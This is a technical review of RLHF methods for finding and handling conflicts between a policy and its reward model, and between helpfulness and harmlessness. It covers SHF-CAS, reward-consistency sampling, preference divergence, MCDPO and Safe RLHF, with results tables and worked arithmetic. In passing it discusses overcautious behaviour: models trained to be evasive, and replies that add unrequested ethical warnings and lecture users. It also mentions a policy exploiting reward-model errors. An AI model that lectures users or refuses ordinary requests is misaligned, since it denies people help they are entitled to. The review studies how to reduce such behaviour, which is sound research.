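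| 4 | −1 | −10 | −1.34 | 1.34 | 2.68 |

The top PACS is about 2.7 and the mean is 1.79.

The second measure, which Liu and colleagues call the Kendall–Tau distance, uses only the rankings. It is the number of pairs of responses that the two models order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. The four responses make six pairs, all ordered differently, so the result is −1. Despite its name, the measure is a correlation, so 1 means complete agreement and *low* values mean disagreement.

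The two measures overlap a lot, because setting a high PACS threshold mostly amounts to requiring a negative correlation between reward and log-probability. If ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two on a prompt, the mean of the squared PACS values is 2(1 − ρ). Mean PACS therefore can't exceed 2, and it can exceed 1.6 only when ρ is below −0.28.

### From scores to labels

The selection algorithm, SHF-CAS (Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling), samples a fixed number of responses to each training prompt, eight in the main experiments. If a prompt's Kendall–Tau value is below a threshold τ, the algorithm computes PACS for each response. If the mean PACS is above a second threshold δ, the algorithm sends the prompt and all its responses for labelling. If more prompts qualify than the budget allows, those with the highest mean PACS go first.

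The developer fine-tunes the reward model on the new labels, then trains the policy against it on the full set of prompts. The developer can repeat the loop until the budget runs out or no prompt passes both thresholds, but each round may help less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining reward models over several rounds reduced the policy's exploitation of their errors, but with diminishing gains.

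Because the algorithm averages over responses, it can miss a prompt with one very bad response. For example, a prompt might have eight responses with evenly spaced rewards and evenly spaced log-probabilities. The two models rank seven of them in the same order, but the policy's most likely response has the lowest reward. That response has a PACS of 3.06, higher than anything in the table above. But the prompt's mean PACS is only 0.76, below every PACS threshold in the main results, and its Kendall–Tau value is a fairly high 0.5. Missing such a prompt is worrying for safety because the bad response is the one the policy is most likely to give.

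### What the labels bought

Liu and colleagues tested the method on models with deliberate gaps in their training. The policy was Pythia-6.9B and the reward model was the much smaller Pythia-1B, both from a family of open models released in 2023. For the safety task, they used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that sorts its examples into 19 categories of harm. They fine-tuned the policy on seven categories and the reward model on eight, with one in common. Most categories were therefore in only one model's fine-tuning data, and about five were in neither's.

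For helpfulness, they trained the two models on slightly overlapping 30% portions of Anthropic's data, so the models differed in the examples they were trained on, but not in the kind of conversation or the topics.

A stronger reward model supplied the labels in one set of runs and GPT-4o in another, with no people involved. The main control used the same procedure with an equal number of randomly chosen responses. The table shows average scores on held-out prompts for the runs labeled by the stronger reward model. Lower safety scores are better.

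| Task | PACS threshold | Random | SHF-CAS | Advantage of SHF-CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (lower is better) | 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 | 0.68 |
| Safety | 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| Safety | 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 | 2.26 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 | 2.11 |
| Helpfulness | 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 | 1.80 |
| Helpfulness | 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 | 2.33 |

Without extra labels, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 3.92 on safety and −2.32 on helpfulness. SHF-CAS beat random choice at every threshold on both tasks, whether the labels came from the stronger reward model or from GPT-4o. The stronger reward model also scored the finished policies, so the GPT-4o result shows that the policy can improve without learning from the model that grades it.

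Liu and colleagues also conclude that raising the threshold improves alignment while sending fewer responses for labelling. The random control undermines this conclusion. Its sample also shrinks as the threshold rises, and its safety score improves by 2.93 points at the highest threshold, compared with 4.50 for SHF-CAS. About two-thirds of the safety improvement, and closer to four-fifths of the helpfulness improvement, therefore appears without any targeting.

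It's odd that random choice did so much better with fewer labels. Fine-tuning on a larger set may have damaged the small reward model, or one run of reinforcement learning may have gone better than another. It's hard to tell, because the main results give a single figure for each setting, with no spread across repeated runs. The comparison within each row is more reliable, and it favours targeting.

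The reported conflict scores are a less useful guide than the rewards to whether the policy improved. After ordinary PPO on helpfulness, mean PACS is 1.85. If the scores are standardised within each prompt, that mean requires an average correlation of −0.71 or lower, but the Kendall–Tau value for the same policy is positive, at 0.27. The evaluation probably scaled its scores in some other way.

Liu and colleagues also put no limit on the labelling budget, ran only one round in these experiments, and didn't compare SHF-CAS with another active learning rule. The results are decent evidence that choosing what to label by policy–reward conflict works better than choosing at random when the reward model is weak and has known gaps, but they don't show how many labels a developer would save.

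### Conflicts that aren't mistakes

A high PACS can have causes that labeling can't fix, most obviously response length. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which is zero or negative. Longer responses therefore tend to get lower totals, as *LBR* (2026) describes for recommendation systems. Reward models often favor longer responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of around 0.3 between reward and length, even for reward models trained to avoid that bias.

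Together, these mean that a prompt whose responses vary in length can show a conflict even when the policy and the reward model don't really disagree about content. In the four-response example, response 1 might just be four times as long as response 4.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, as Lu and colleagues do, removes the simplest part of the problem but may overcorrect. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that tokens late in a response tend to have higher log-probabilities than early ones, which raises the average for long responses. A fairer check would be to compare responses of similar length, or to test whether PACS still predicts reward-model errors when length is held fixed.

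The formula behind PACS is also flawed. In the result that DPO starts from, the best policy's log-probability is log π₀ + r/β plus a constant for the prompt, where π₀ is the starting copy of the model, r is the reward and β is the penalty weight. PACS leaves out π₀ and β and assumes that log-probability rises in step with reward. That would be right if the starting copy gave every response the same probability, but it never does.

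Suppose the log-probabilities in the table belong to the starting copy, and a developer then trains the policy perfectly against the reward model. With β = 0.2, the new log-probabilities are −30, −25, −20 and −15, apart from a shared constant. The order is still completely reversed and the top PACS is still 2.68, even though training has nothing left to correct. With β = 0.1, all four responses become equally likely, and with β = 0.05, the policy and the reward model agree completely. Whether a prompt counts as a conflict can therefore depend on the size of the penalty.

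Standardising within each prompt is also a problem because it discards the size of the reward differences. If the four rewards were 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01, PACS would be the same. Eight nearly identical refusals could score as highly as a mixture of refusals and bomb-making instructions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge something similar. They say PACS rises on the safety task as the policy gets safer because the remaining conflicts are subtle and low-stakes, and small differences in judgment produce high scores. A developer paying for labels would want to skip such conflicts.

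### Mistakes that don't conflict

Finding prompts that neither model understands is a weaker reason to look for conflict than it first appears. If two models are guessing independently, their rankings should be unrelated rather than opposed, so the Kendall–Tau value should average zero. With eight responses, it would fall to about −0.29 or lower by chance on one prompt in five. Some prompts that neither model understands will therefore pass the thresholds, but most will not. A consistent reversal suggests that at least one model has learned a rule, perhaps a bad one such as preferring longer responses.

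The models may also be wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random errors. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models.

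These were exam questions, not preferences between responses, so the figures don't carry over directly. But a policy and its reward model often share an ancestor, as the two Pythia models do. If both have picked up the same error, the policy gives the bad response a high probability, the reward model scores it highly, and PACS is close to zero. RLHF will then strengthen the error, while the selection rule directs labellers to other prompts. A developer using SHF-CAS should reserve part of the budget for randomly chosen prompts, if only to estimate how often this happens.

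The Pythia experiments don't show how serious this is for current systems. Their policy is almost seven times the size of the reward model, which makes it more plausible that the policy contains useful information the reward model lacks. With two strong models from the same family, there might be fewer conflicts, and agreement might be less reassuring. Lu and colleagues' finding that reward-model mistakes persisted up to 70 billion parameters suggests that larger models still need better labels, but it doesn't show that PACS would find where they are needed.

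### When the policy's own responses are not enough

SHF-CAS collects human labels only on responses that the policy has written. This keeps the labels relevant, as Hu and colleagues recommended, but the policy may not yet write anything worth preferring. If all eight replies to a harmful request either flatly refuse or comply, labeling them can't train the policy to give the "hostage negotiator" reply that Anthropic's researchers wanted.

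Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* how much this depends on the model. They used DPO to train each model on either its own responses or an existing collection, with the same reward model labelling both. Llama-3-8B's win rate against a set of reference answers rose by 9.45 points with its own responses and 3.14 with the collection. For Zephyr, the gains were 5.58 and 12.65. But after Zephyr had trained on the collection, a second round on its own responses added 12.51 points, while a second round on the collection added 3.00.

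Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples and only later benefits most from its own. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) also found that a model's own responses helped most with mathematics and coding, while existing responses helped more with open-ended requests such as creative writing. Answering safety prompts often takes judgment and tact, so relying on the model's own responses alone would be unwise.

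Some of the reward model's errors may be fixable without new labels. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy has become more likely to write. This method beat standard PPO and DPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. Reweighting can't supply information about a category of harm that nobody labelled, but it costs little, so a developer should try it before paying people to review conflicts.

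### Taking the method to two objectives

Liu and colleagues ran separate experiments for safety and helpfulness, each with its own reward model, so the conflict they measure is between the policy and the reward model within a single objective. A high PACS on safety means that the policy's probabilities don't match the safety scores. It doesn't directly show whether safety conflicts with helpfulness.

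A conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness can easily be mistaken for an error in the reward model. Suppose a policy trained to be helpful assigns high probability to a detailed answer to a risky question, and a harmlessness reward model correctly scores that answer low. PACS will be high, but a person asked which response is safer will confirm the reward model's score. Their label will add almost nothing to the reward model's training, and the developer will still have to decide how much helpfulness to give up.

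To tell these cases apart, a developer could score the same responses with a separate reward model for each objective and compute PACS for each. If the policy matches the helpfulness scores but not the harmlessness scores, and the two sets of scores conflict, a real trade-off is a likely explanation. If the two reward models agree and the policy conflicts with both, a trade-off is much less likely, and a person should check whether the policy has a bad habit or the reward models share an error. Xu, Tong and colleagues already use reward models to estimate conflict between objectives in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*.

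However, the scores would need a common scale across prompts. For the three replies to the manipulation request in Vu and colleagues' experiments, the helpfulness scores span 13.25 points and the harmlessness scores only 2.38. Standardising within the prompt changes these spans to 2.1 and 2.4, which makes the small safety differences among three harmless replies look larger than the difference between useful advice and a bare refusal. With a rule based on the standardised scores, people would end up comparing the refusals.

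## The case for removing or rewriting conflicting examples

A response on which the helpfulness and harmlessness signals disagree may be a bad training example, although developers who buy labels for such responses assume they are useful. Suppose a worker who judges only helpfulness chooses a reply that gives a senator's home address over one that declines. DPO then makes the whole chosen reply more likely, because nothing in the loss separates its responsive tone from the address. The policy learns to be more helpful by being less safe, and it may do the same on other requests.

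If the developer also buys a harmlessness label for a conflicting pair, the two labels largely cancel out. The developer has then paid for both without training the policy on a good answer. It would be better to drop the pair or replace it with one whose preferred response is both more helpful and safer. Reward models can do either without human involvement.

### A rule for which pairs to keep

Xu and colleagues call a pair reward-consistent if the winning response scores higher than the losing one on every objective. They found that 60% of pairs in HelpSteer2 fail this test for helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of those failures may be labelling errors rather than conflicts between the two objectives, since a pair also fails if the losing response is really better on both.

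Their theory concerns MODPO and SPO, two variants of DPO that train on labels for one objective while taking scores for a second one into account. Both variants multiply each pair's gradient by a weight:

σ( r̂(loser) − r̂(winner) + (w₂/w₁) × [r₂(winner) − r₂(loser)] )

Here r̂ is the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities, r₂ is the score on the second objective, and w₁ and w₂ set how much each objective counts. Suppose the objectives count equally and the policy has no preference yet. Without the second objective, the weight is 0.5. If the winner scores 2 points higher on the second objective, the weight rises to 0.88, and if it scores 2 points lower, the weight falls to 0.12. In general, by Xu and colleagues' lemma, adding the second objective reinforces the original gradient for consistent pairs and works against it for inconsistent ones.

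However, the weight is always positive, so the second objective can shrink an update but never reverse it. If the helpfulness label favours a dangerous answer, MODPO and SPO still make that answer more likely, just by a smaller amount. This is a good argument for removing the pair altogether.

The lemma describes a single update on a single pair, and that update may affect other prompts quite differently, so the lemma doesn't support the larger conclusion that consistent data ensures improvement on every objective. Most of the experiments also use ordinary DPO, whose loss has no term for a second objective. The case for the rule therefore depends on the experiments.

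### What a harmless model learns from each kind of pair

Xu and colleagues first trained a Llama 3 model to be harmless, using 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used this model's implied rewards to sort the pairs in UltraFeedback into consistent and inconsistent ones. They then trained the model to be helpful on all the pairs, only the consistent ones, or only the inconsistent ones.

A safety classifier measured harmlessness by checking each model's replies to harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench. GPT-4o measured helpfulness by comparing each model's replies to ordinary instructions with those of the model before any preference training.

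| Pairs used for helpfulness training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the harmless model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Consistent only | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| Inconsistent only | 43.1% | 74.1% |

Training on all the pairs lowered harmlessness by 34 points. Training on only the inconsistent pairs, a smaller set, lowered it by 47 points, so the drop can't simply come from more training.

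The amount of training might explain part of the good result for consistent pairs, though. The model trained on them gained 7 points of helpfulness, compared with 36 from the full dataset. A model trained on less data tends to stay closer to where it started, which in this case was very harmless and not very helpful. Xu and colleagues suggest that the dataset's size may have limited helpfulness, but they didn't train on a random subset of the same size to check.

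If a developer deletes the inconsistent pairs, the model loses most of the helpfulness it could have learned from the dataset, so the developer needs to replace them.

### Sampling new replies until a pair agrees

Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS), Xu and colleagues' replacement method, has the model write eight new replies to each prompt and adds the two original replies. Reward models score all ten on every objective. RCS then compares all 45 possible pairs and discards the inconsistent ones. If the model has already had harmlessness training, RCS picks the remaining pair with the largest gap in helpfulness. If the model is learning both objectives at once, RCS picks the remaining pair with the largest gap in a weighted sum of the scores.

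In one example, a user asks whether siblings should be allowed to marry. One reply gives genetic and legal reasons against it and scores 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness. A vaguer reply scores 0.5 and 0.8, and a bare "no" scores 0.4 and 1.0. The only consistent pair is the first reply over the second, because the first scores higher on both measures. The bare "no" is the most harmless but also the least helpful, so it can't be preferred in any consistent pair. This is useful because Anthropic's early harmlessness data taught models to be evasive.

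After training on RCS pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts, the harmless model reached a helpful win rate of 71.1%, almost as high as with the original dataset. Its harmless rate fell by 6 points to 84.4%, compared with a 34-point drop with the original dataset. For 10,000 prompts, sampling took 15 minutes and training took 40 minutes.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the consistency rule. On HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues also trained a model on the pairs with the largest helpfulness gap, without requiring consistency. It scored 70.0% on harmlessness and 69.6% on helpfulness. With the rule, harmlessness was about 14 points higher, at 84.2%, and helpfulness about 7 points lower, at 62.9%, so there was still a trade-off, although a more favorable one.

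Training on both objectives at once gives the cleanest comparison. The original labels gave a harmless rate of 56.2% and a helpful win rate of 71.1%. Sampling new replies and choosing the pair with the largest gap in combined score gave 94.0% and 70.1%. Adding the consistency rule gave 96.3% and 77.0%. Nearly all of the improvement in harmlessness came from new replies and scores on both objectives, while the rule mainly improved helpfulness, which is surprising for a method meant to protect safety. This is probably because a flat refusal can win on combined score by being much safer than the other reply, even when it is less helpful, and the rule excludes such pairs.

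The RCS model's harmless rate was only 66.5% on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests that are harder to recognise, although the two strongest alternatives did worse. A harmlessness score may also reward needless warnings when the request is innocent. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, a software developer asks how to get the most out of OpenAI's models, and RCS selects a winning reply that warns against generating unethical or illegal content, which the user hadn't suggested doing. Enough pairs like this could teach a model to lecture people, and the helpfulness test would reveal the problem only if GPT-4o gave such replies lower scores.

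Xu and colleagues also found that including some inconsistent pairs can be useful. They added back some original pairs whose preferred response scored slightly worse on harmlessness. When these made up 10% of the data, helpfulness rose from 71.1% to 73.0% and harmlessness fell from 84.4% to 82.1%. At 20%, helpfulness reached 74.3%, but harmlessness dropped to 75.0%. They suggest future methods could keep inconsistent pairs for certain kinds of prompts.

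Li and colleagues use a stricter test, requiring a new reply to beat both original replies on every objective. Their method trains a separate model for each objective and blends the models in different proportions to draft varied replies. The blended models then review each draft for flaws and rewrite it. If a rewritten reply scores above both originals, it becomes the preferred reply in two new pairs, one against each original. On BeaverTails, this raised average reward by 2.1 for helpfulness and 3.0 for harmlessness.

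### Preference divergence

Reward consistency is a yes-or-no test. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead rank pairs by how strongly the other objectives support the label. They assume that each pair has a label for only one objective, so their method needs no more labels than ordinary DPO. For each objective, they train a small reward model on the pairs labelled for it and use that model to score the rest of the dataset.

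For a pair with a label for objective k, the preference divergence is

PD = − Σ [ rⱼ(winner) − rⱼ(loser) ], summed over every objective j other than k

A negative preference divergence means that the other objectives, taken together, also favour the winner. Suppose the winner on helpfulness leads by 0.8 on honesty and 0.5 on truthfulness but trails by 0.2 on instruction following. The preference divergence is then −1.1. If the helpfulness label had favoured the other response, it would be +1.1.

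The formula comes from extending DPO to maximise the average of all the rewards. With κ objectives, the loss for one pair is −log σ(κM + PD), where M is the margin inside the ordinary DPO loss. M is zero at the start of training, so the pair with a PD of −1.1 gets a weight of 0.75 and the pair with a PD of +1.1 gets 0.25. As with MODPO, disagreement from the other objectives weakens the update but doesn't reverse it.

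Calculating this loss throughout training takes a lot of compute, and errors in the reward models directly affect the policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore select the pairs with the most negative values in advance and train on them with ordinary DPO. They prove that, for a fixed number of pairs, this choice minimises both an upper and a lower bound on the extended loss. The proof assumes that training produces a much larger margin between winners and losers on the selected pairs than on the rest. With four objectives and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest margin on the selected pairs has to exceed an upper limit on the average margin for the other pairs by at least 1.5. Minimising both bounds doesn't guarantee minimising the loss between them, and the loss gives every objective equal weight.

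Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did better when trained on a selected 30% of 63,452 UltraFeedback pairs than when trained on all of them. Corrected for answer length, its win rate against GPT-4 was 26.1% with the selected pairs, 21.1% with the full dataset, and 19.6% with a random 30%. Selecting the pairs and training on them took 18.6 GPU hours, compared with 33.6 for training on the full dataset.

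A simpler filter, which used a single reward model for overall quality, came fairly close at 23.3%. It therefore achieved more than half of the advantage over random choice without measuring conflict between objectives.

Zhang and colleagues also trained on the 30% of pairs with the highest preference divergence, in three versions of the dataset with increasing amounts of conflict. They scored each model against one trained on the full dataset with overall quality labels, so that a score of 1 means as many wins as losses. The starting model scored 0.64. After training on the most conflicting pairs, it scored 0.63, 0.59 and 0.47. Training on the pairs with the most agreement gave scores between 1.21 and 1.24. In a separate test on sales scripts for the shopping service Taobao Live, training on the most conflicting 30% also left the model worse than before.

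Zhang and colleagues conclude that conflicting examples are harmful and that developers should discard them, but their definition of conflict nearly guarantees this result. They assume there is one correct overall preference and define a conflict as a label on a single objective that contradicts it. They state that these conflicts come mainly from poor data and not from real trade-offs between objectives. Their datasets fit that assumption. They paired the response with the highest average rating with a random alternative, then chose the winner by one randomly selected objective. When that objective disagrees with the rest, the "winner" is usually the worse response overall, so we should expect a model to get worse by imitating it.

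UltraFeedback's four objectives do not include harmlessness, and a good answer can usually satisfy all of them. If the truthfulness label disagrees with the other three, one of the labels may well be a mistake. But on a request for bomb-making instructions, a harmlessness label that disagrees with three other objectives is the one that matters.

Adding up the scores is risky for the same reason. Suppose a clear, accurate answer to a criminal's question is labelled the more helpful of a pair, leads by 0.9 on each of two other objectives and trails by 1.0 on harmlessness. The pair's preference divergence is −0.8, so the method treats the objectives as agreeing, whereas Xu and colleagues' rule would reject the pair. This problem doesn't arise with only two objectives, because there is only one remaining score and no others to offset it.

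### When a filter removes good data

A filter can also compare gradients instead of scores. *CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model learning preferences in ten languages. It removes the conflicting parts of the languages' gradients, combines the rest into one direction, and keeps the half of each language's pairs whose gradients align best with it. After five rounds, Llama-3-8B trained on the kept pairs beat its original version 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% when trained on all the pairs. Keeping the pairs with the largest gap in the model's own quality ratings gave 70.6%, so a plain quality filter again achieved much of the gain.

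CONGRAD removed a pair of replies to a Chinese prompt about a special dinner. The preferred reply describes a family reunion with dumplings and a grandmother's recipe, and the rejected one describes a fantasy banquet with roast beef. The label is sensible, and the researchers call the data valid, but CONGRAD dropped the pair because it taught something that the other languages didn't share. The same filtering could remove a safety dataset's few examples of a rare kind of harm.

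### Learning from conflicting pairs

The damage from conflicting pairs may come from how DPO uses them. Standard DPO uses only the overall winner of each pair, so it reinforces everything about that response. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces MCDPO, which trains an image generator with a list of results for each pair, such as a win for beauty and a loss for matching the prompt.

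Suppose image A is more beautiful and image B matches the prompt better. Training makes A more likely relative to B under the condition "win on beauty, lose on matching", and does the reverse under the opposite condition. The two updates no longer have to cancel, because the model can respond differently to each condition. When generating an image, the user sets the condition to a win on every criterion.

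Jang and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, giving each the same data budget. The table shows how often the trained model's images beat the original model's, averaged over six automatic measures.

| Training pairs | Standard DPO | MCDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.7% | 81.1% |
| Without conflicts | 78.7% | not reported |
| Conflicting only | 59.0% | 77.0% |

MCDPO learned more from conflicting pairs alone than standard DPO learned from random ones, even though no conflicting pair contains an image that is better on every criterion, which is the kind of image the model then had to produce. So conflicting pairs contain information that standard DPO doesn't use.

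The comparison was uneven, since MCDPO had labels on five measures for every pair, extra network components and a preliminary round of training. The additional labels probably weren't enough by themselves to produce its result, since merging separate DPO models trained on each measure gave only 63.8%. Four of the six evaluation measures also supplied training labels, but MCDPO with conflicting pairs beat standard DPO with random pairs on the other two as well.

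The table also supports filtering. Standard DPO trained on pairs without conflicts scored 78.7%, compared with 77.0% for MCDPO trained on conflicting pairs. A developer who wants to keep using standard DPO has good reason to filter out the conflicting pairs. A developer who can change the training method has reason to keep all the pairs, since MCDPO trained on random pairs did best, though it matched images to prompts slightly less well than standard DPO (57.6% to 60.4%).

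Applying the idea to safety would create a new problem. A language model trained this way would learn how to respond under the condition "win on helpfulness, lose on harmlessness", which roughly describes a dangerous answer. An image generator does no harm by producing beautiful pictures unrelated to the prompt, but the developer of a language model would have to make sure that users could never set the equivalent condition.

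### What to train on and what to collect

A developer has to decide which labelled pairs to train on and, separately, which prompts need more data. Both the evidence for filtering and Vu and colleagues' finding that excluding conflicting pairs lowers reward apply almost entirely to the first decision. A pair can be a poor training example and still show that its prompt needs a better reply. If the only replies to a request are a dangerous answer and a flat refusal, the developer may do best to delete the pair but keep the prompt and collect a better reply.

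Resampling can show whether the model is already able to write a good reply to a prompt. If it writes one within eight attempts, the developer can train on that reply without paying anyone. If it doesn't, labelling more of its replies won't help much. The prompts on which resampling fails are therefore the ones that need new data.

Xu and colleagues showed that the share of prompts for which RCS found no consistent pair falls as the number of samples rises from 2 to 16. They used this to argue that RCS yields about as much data as the original dataset, but they didn't look for better replies to the prompts where it found no pair.

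Their rule would need changing to produce a useful list, because it is very easy to pass. With two objectives and no tied scores, a prompt fails only if its ten replies contain no consistent pair, which requires the helpfulness ranking to be the exact reverse of the harmlessness ranking. If the two rankings were unrelated, that would happen about once in 3.6 million prompts. A failure is therefore strong evidence that the objectives are opposed on that prompt, but many prompts that need data will pass. For example, if the replies are nine refusals and one dangerous answer, one refusal will almost always be slightly better than another on both objectives. The prompt then passes because of that pair, even though the policy learns nothing from it about how to handle the request.

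Li and colleagues' rule is too strict for this purpose. To beat both original replies to the request for the senator's address, a new reply would have to be more helpful than giving the address and safer than refusing. The rule would also reject the advice on empathy and communication from the manipulation example if the original pair included the safest refusal, because that refusal scored slightly higher on harmlessness.

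A better test would be whether any reply is much more helpful than the safest refusal and nearly as safe. The advice on empathy passes, so the developer can leave that prompt alone. For the senator's address, a reply with the public contact details of the senator's office might pass. If the model never produces such a reply, the developer adds the prompt to the list.

The next step should be to generate replies with a stronger model. Xu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on RCS pairs made from its own replies, and it reached 80.8% on harmlessness and 62.0% on helpfulness. When the pairs came from a larger Llama 3 model's replies, it reached 90.4% and 65.1%. They used the larger model for every prompt, so the result doesn't show how many failures it would fix, but it suggests that the quality of the available replies was limiting the small model. People could then write replies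 for the prompts that still lack a good one, which is more useful here than choosing between two bad replies. If 300 of 10,000 prompts remained and each reply cost $10, they would cost $3,000 in total.

Some prompts on the list won't need a new reply, but someone has to read each prompt to find out which. The reward model may have scored a good reply incorrectly, or a refusal may be the right answer because there is no safe way to be more helpful. As with SHF-CAS, developers should also check a random sample of the prompts that pass, because RCS could choose a dangerous answer as a winner if the harmlessness reward model wrongly scores it as safe.

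## The case for handling conflict in the optimiser

The MCDPO results suggest that the damage from conflicting pairs comes from how training uses them. If so, new labels would go through the same faulty step, and the developer should keep the data as it is and look for better weights, a safety constraint or a different update rule.

### When opposed gradients do harm

Each objective's gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves that objective fastest. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. Training follows the sum of the gradients, which may still improve both objectives even when the gradients conflict.

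Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) for helpfulness and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) for harmlessness. Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.6. Their sum is (0.4, 0.8). A small step along this sum improves each objective in proportion to the dot product of the sum and that objective's gradient. The dot product is 0.4 in both cases, so both objectives improve despite the conflict.

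If the harmlessness gradient were three times as long, g₂ would be (−1.8, 2.4). The angle between the two gradients would stay the same, but following their sum would now make helpfulness worse.

| Update | Direction | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, equal lengths | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Plain sum, g₂ three times as long | (−0.8, 2.4) | −0.8 | 7.2 |
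| PCGrad, g₂ three times as long | (0.64, 2.88) | 0.64 | 5.76 |

The last row uses PCGrad, the repair that Yu and colleagues propose. When the cosine is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other one:

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂, and the same for g₂ with the roles swapped

Here g₁ becomes (0.64, 0.48) and g₂ becomes (0, 2.4). Their sum improves both objectives, at the cost of somewhat slower progress on harmlessness.

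A negative cosine alone doesn't show that training is doing harm. Adding the two gradients harms the first objective only if the second gradient is longer than the first by a factor of more than 1 divided by the absolute value of the cosine, which is 1.67 in this example. If the gradients are equal in length, their sum harms neither objective in this way, whatever the angle between them. Yu and colleagues likewise expect conflict to harm training when it coincides with a large difference in length and a loss that curves sharply, because a full-sized step then gains less on the dominant objective, and loses more on the other, than the gradients predict.

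The PCGrad update can also be written as 2.8g₁ + 1.2g₂, which has the same direction as an update that weights helpfulness at 70% and harmlessness at 30%. With two objectives, the gradient methods described below all produce a weighted sum of the same two gradients. They differ in how they choose the weights at each step, so the natural baseline for them is a good pair of fixed weights.

Some methods change only one of the two conflicting gradients. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) projects the gradient of a user's task when it opposes the safety gradient, and leaves the safety gradient intact. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does roughly the reverse, projecting safety gradients away from directions associated with general capabilities. The developer has to decide which goal takes priority, because the geometry of the gradients doesn't determine it.

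### Tightening a safety constraint during training

Dai and colleagues replace the fixed weight with a limit on harm. Their workers labelled helpfulness and safety separately, and agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall verdict. They then trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) gives another reason to separate the two. Reward models trained on both objectives did worse than single-objective ones across its tests, and the two objectives shared nearly half of the neurons associated with them.

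Unlike an ordinary reward model, the cost model has a meaningful zero. The workers marked each response as safe or unsafe as well as comparing it with another, and the training loss pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. The method, Safe RLHF, can therefore aim for the highest average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

It does this with a multiplier, λ. The policy trains on the reward minus λ times the cost. λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. Suppose a dangerous answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −2. With λ = 0.5, the dangerous answer scores 2 and the refusal 0. With λ = 2, the dangerous answer scores −1 and the refusal 3. If the policy keeps giving dangerous answers, λ will rise until the refusal scores higher.

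Human evaluators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the test prompts harmful before Safe RLHF and 2.45% after three rounds of it, and they also rated the final model as more helpful. Dai and colleagues compared the method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights favoured one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did.

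The optimiser doesn't account for all of the fall to 2.45%. By the second round, the model already responded safely to most of the original safety prompts, so researchers attacked it to find new weaknesses and added prompts that exposed them. Dai and colleagues say this helped make the models more harmless. Their result is therefore partly evidence for collecting new data.

The constraint also allows some harmful responses. Dai and colleagues first write it as a limit on the cost of every response, then replace it with a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee a limit on every response. Nine refusals with a cost of −3 each and one set of bomb-making instructions with a cost of 20 have an average cost of −0.7, which would satisfy a limit of zero.

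### Rescaling or correcting the gradients

An average limit can also let training stop too soon. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, applied Safe RLHF to a version of Mistral-7B that was already close to the limit. The model's share of harmless responses barely changed, from 69.2% to 68.4%. They suspect λ fell too quickly for the policy to keep learning about safety.

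GAPO adapts an older method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). MGDA considers every weighted average of the gradients and picks the shortest. If that average is zero, no small step improves every objective. Otherwise, a small step along it improves them all, and at the same rate if every objective gets some weight. In the two-parameter example with the longer g₂, MGDA moves along (0.42, 0.49) and improves each objective by 0.42, although harmlessness could have improved much faster.

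GAPO first divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, and then applies the same rule. In the example, dividing by length makes harmlessness improve three times as fast as helpfulness, and dividing by the square makes it improve nine times as fast. The reasoning is that an objective with a longer gradient probably has more room to improve.

With two objectives, the first version of GAPO rescales the gradients to the same length and adds them, because the shortest weighted average of two gradients of length 1 is always their midpoint. It does this without checking whether the gradients conflict, so any improvement should be attributed to the rescaling.

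The table shows scores on PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, where higher is better.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
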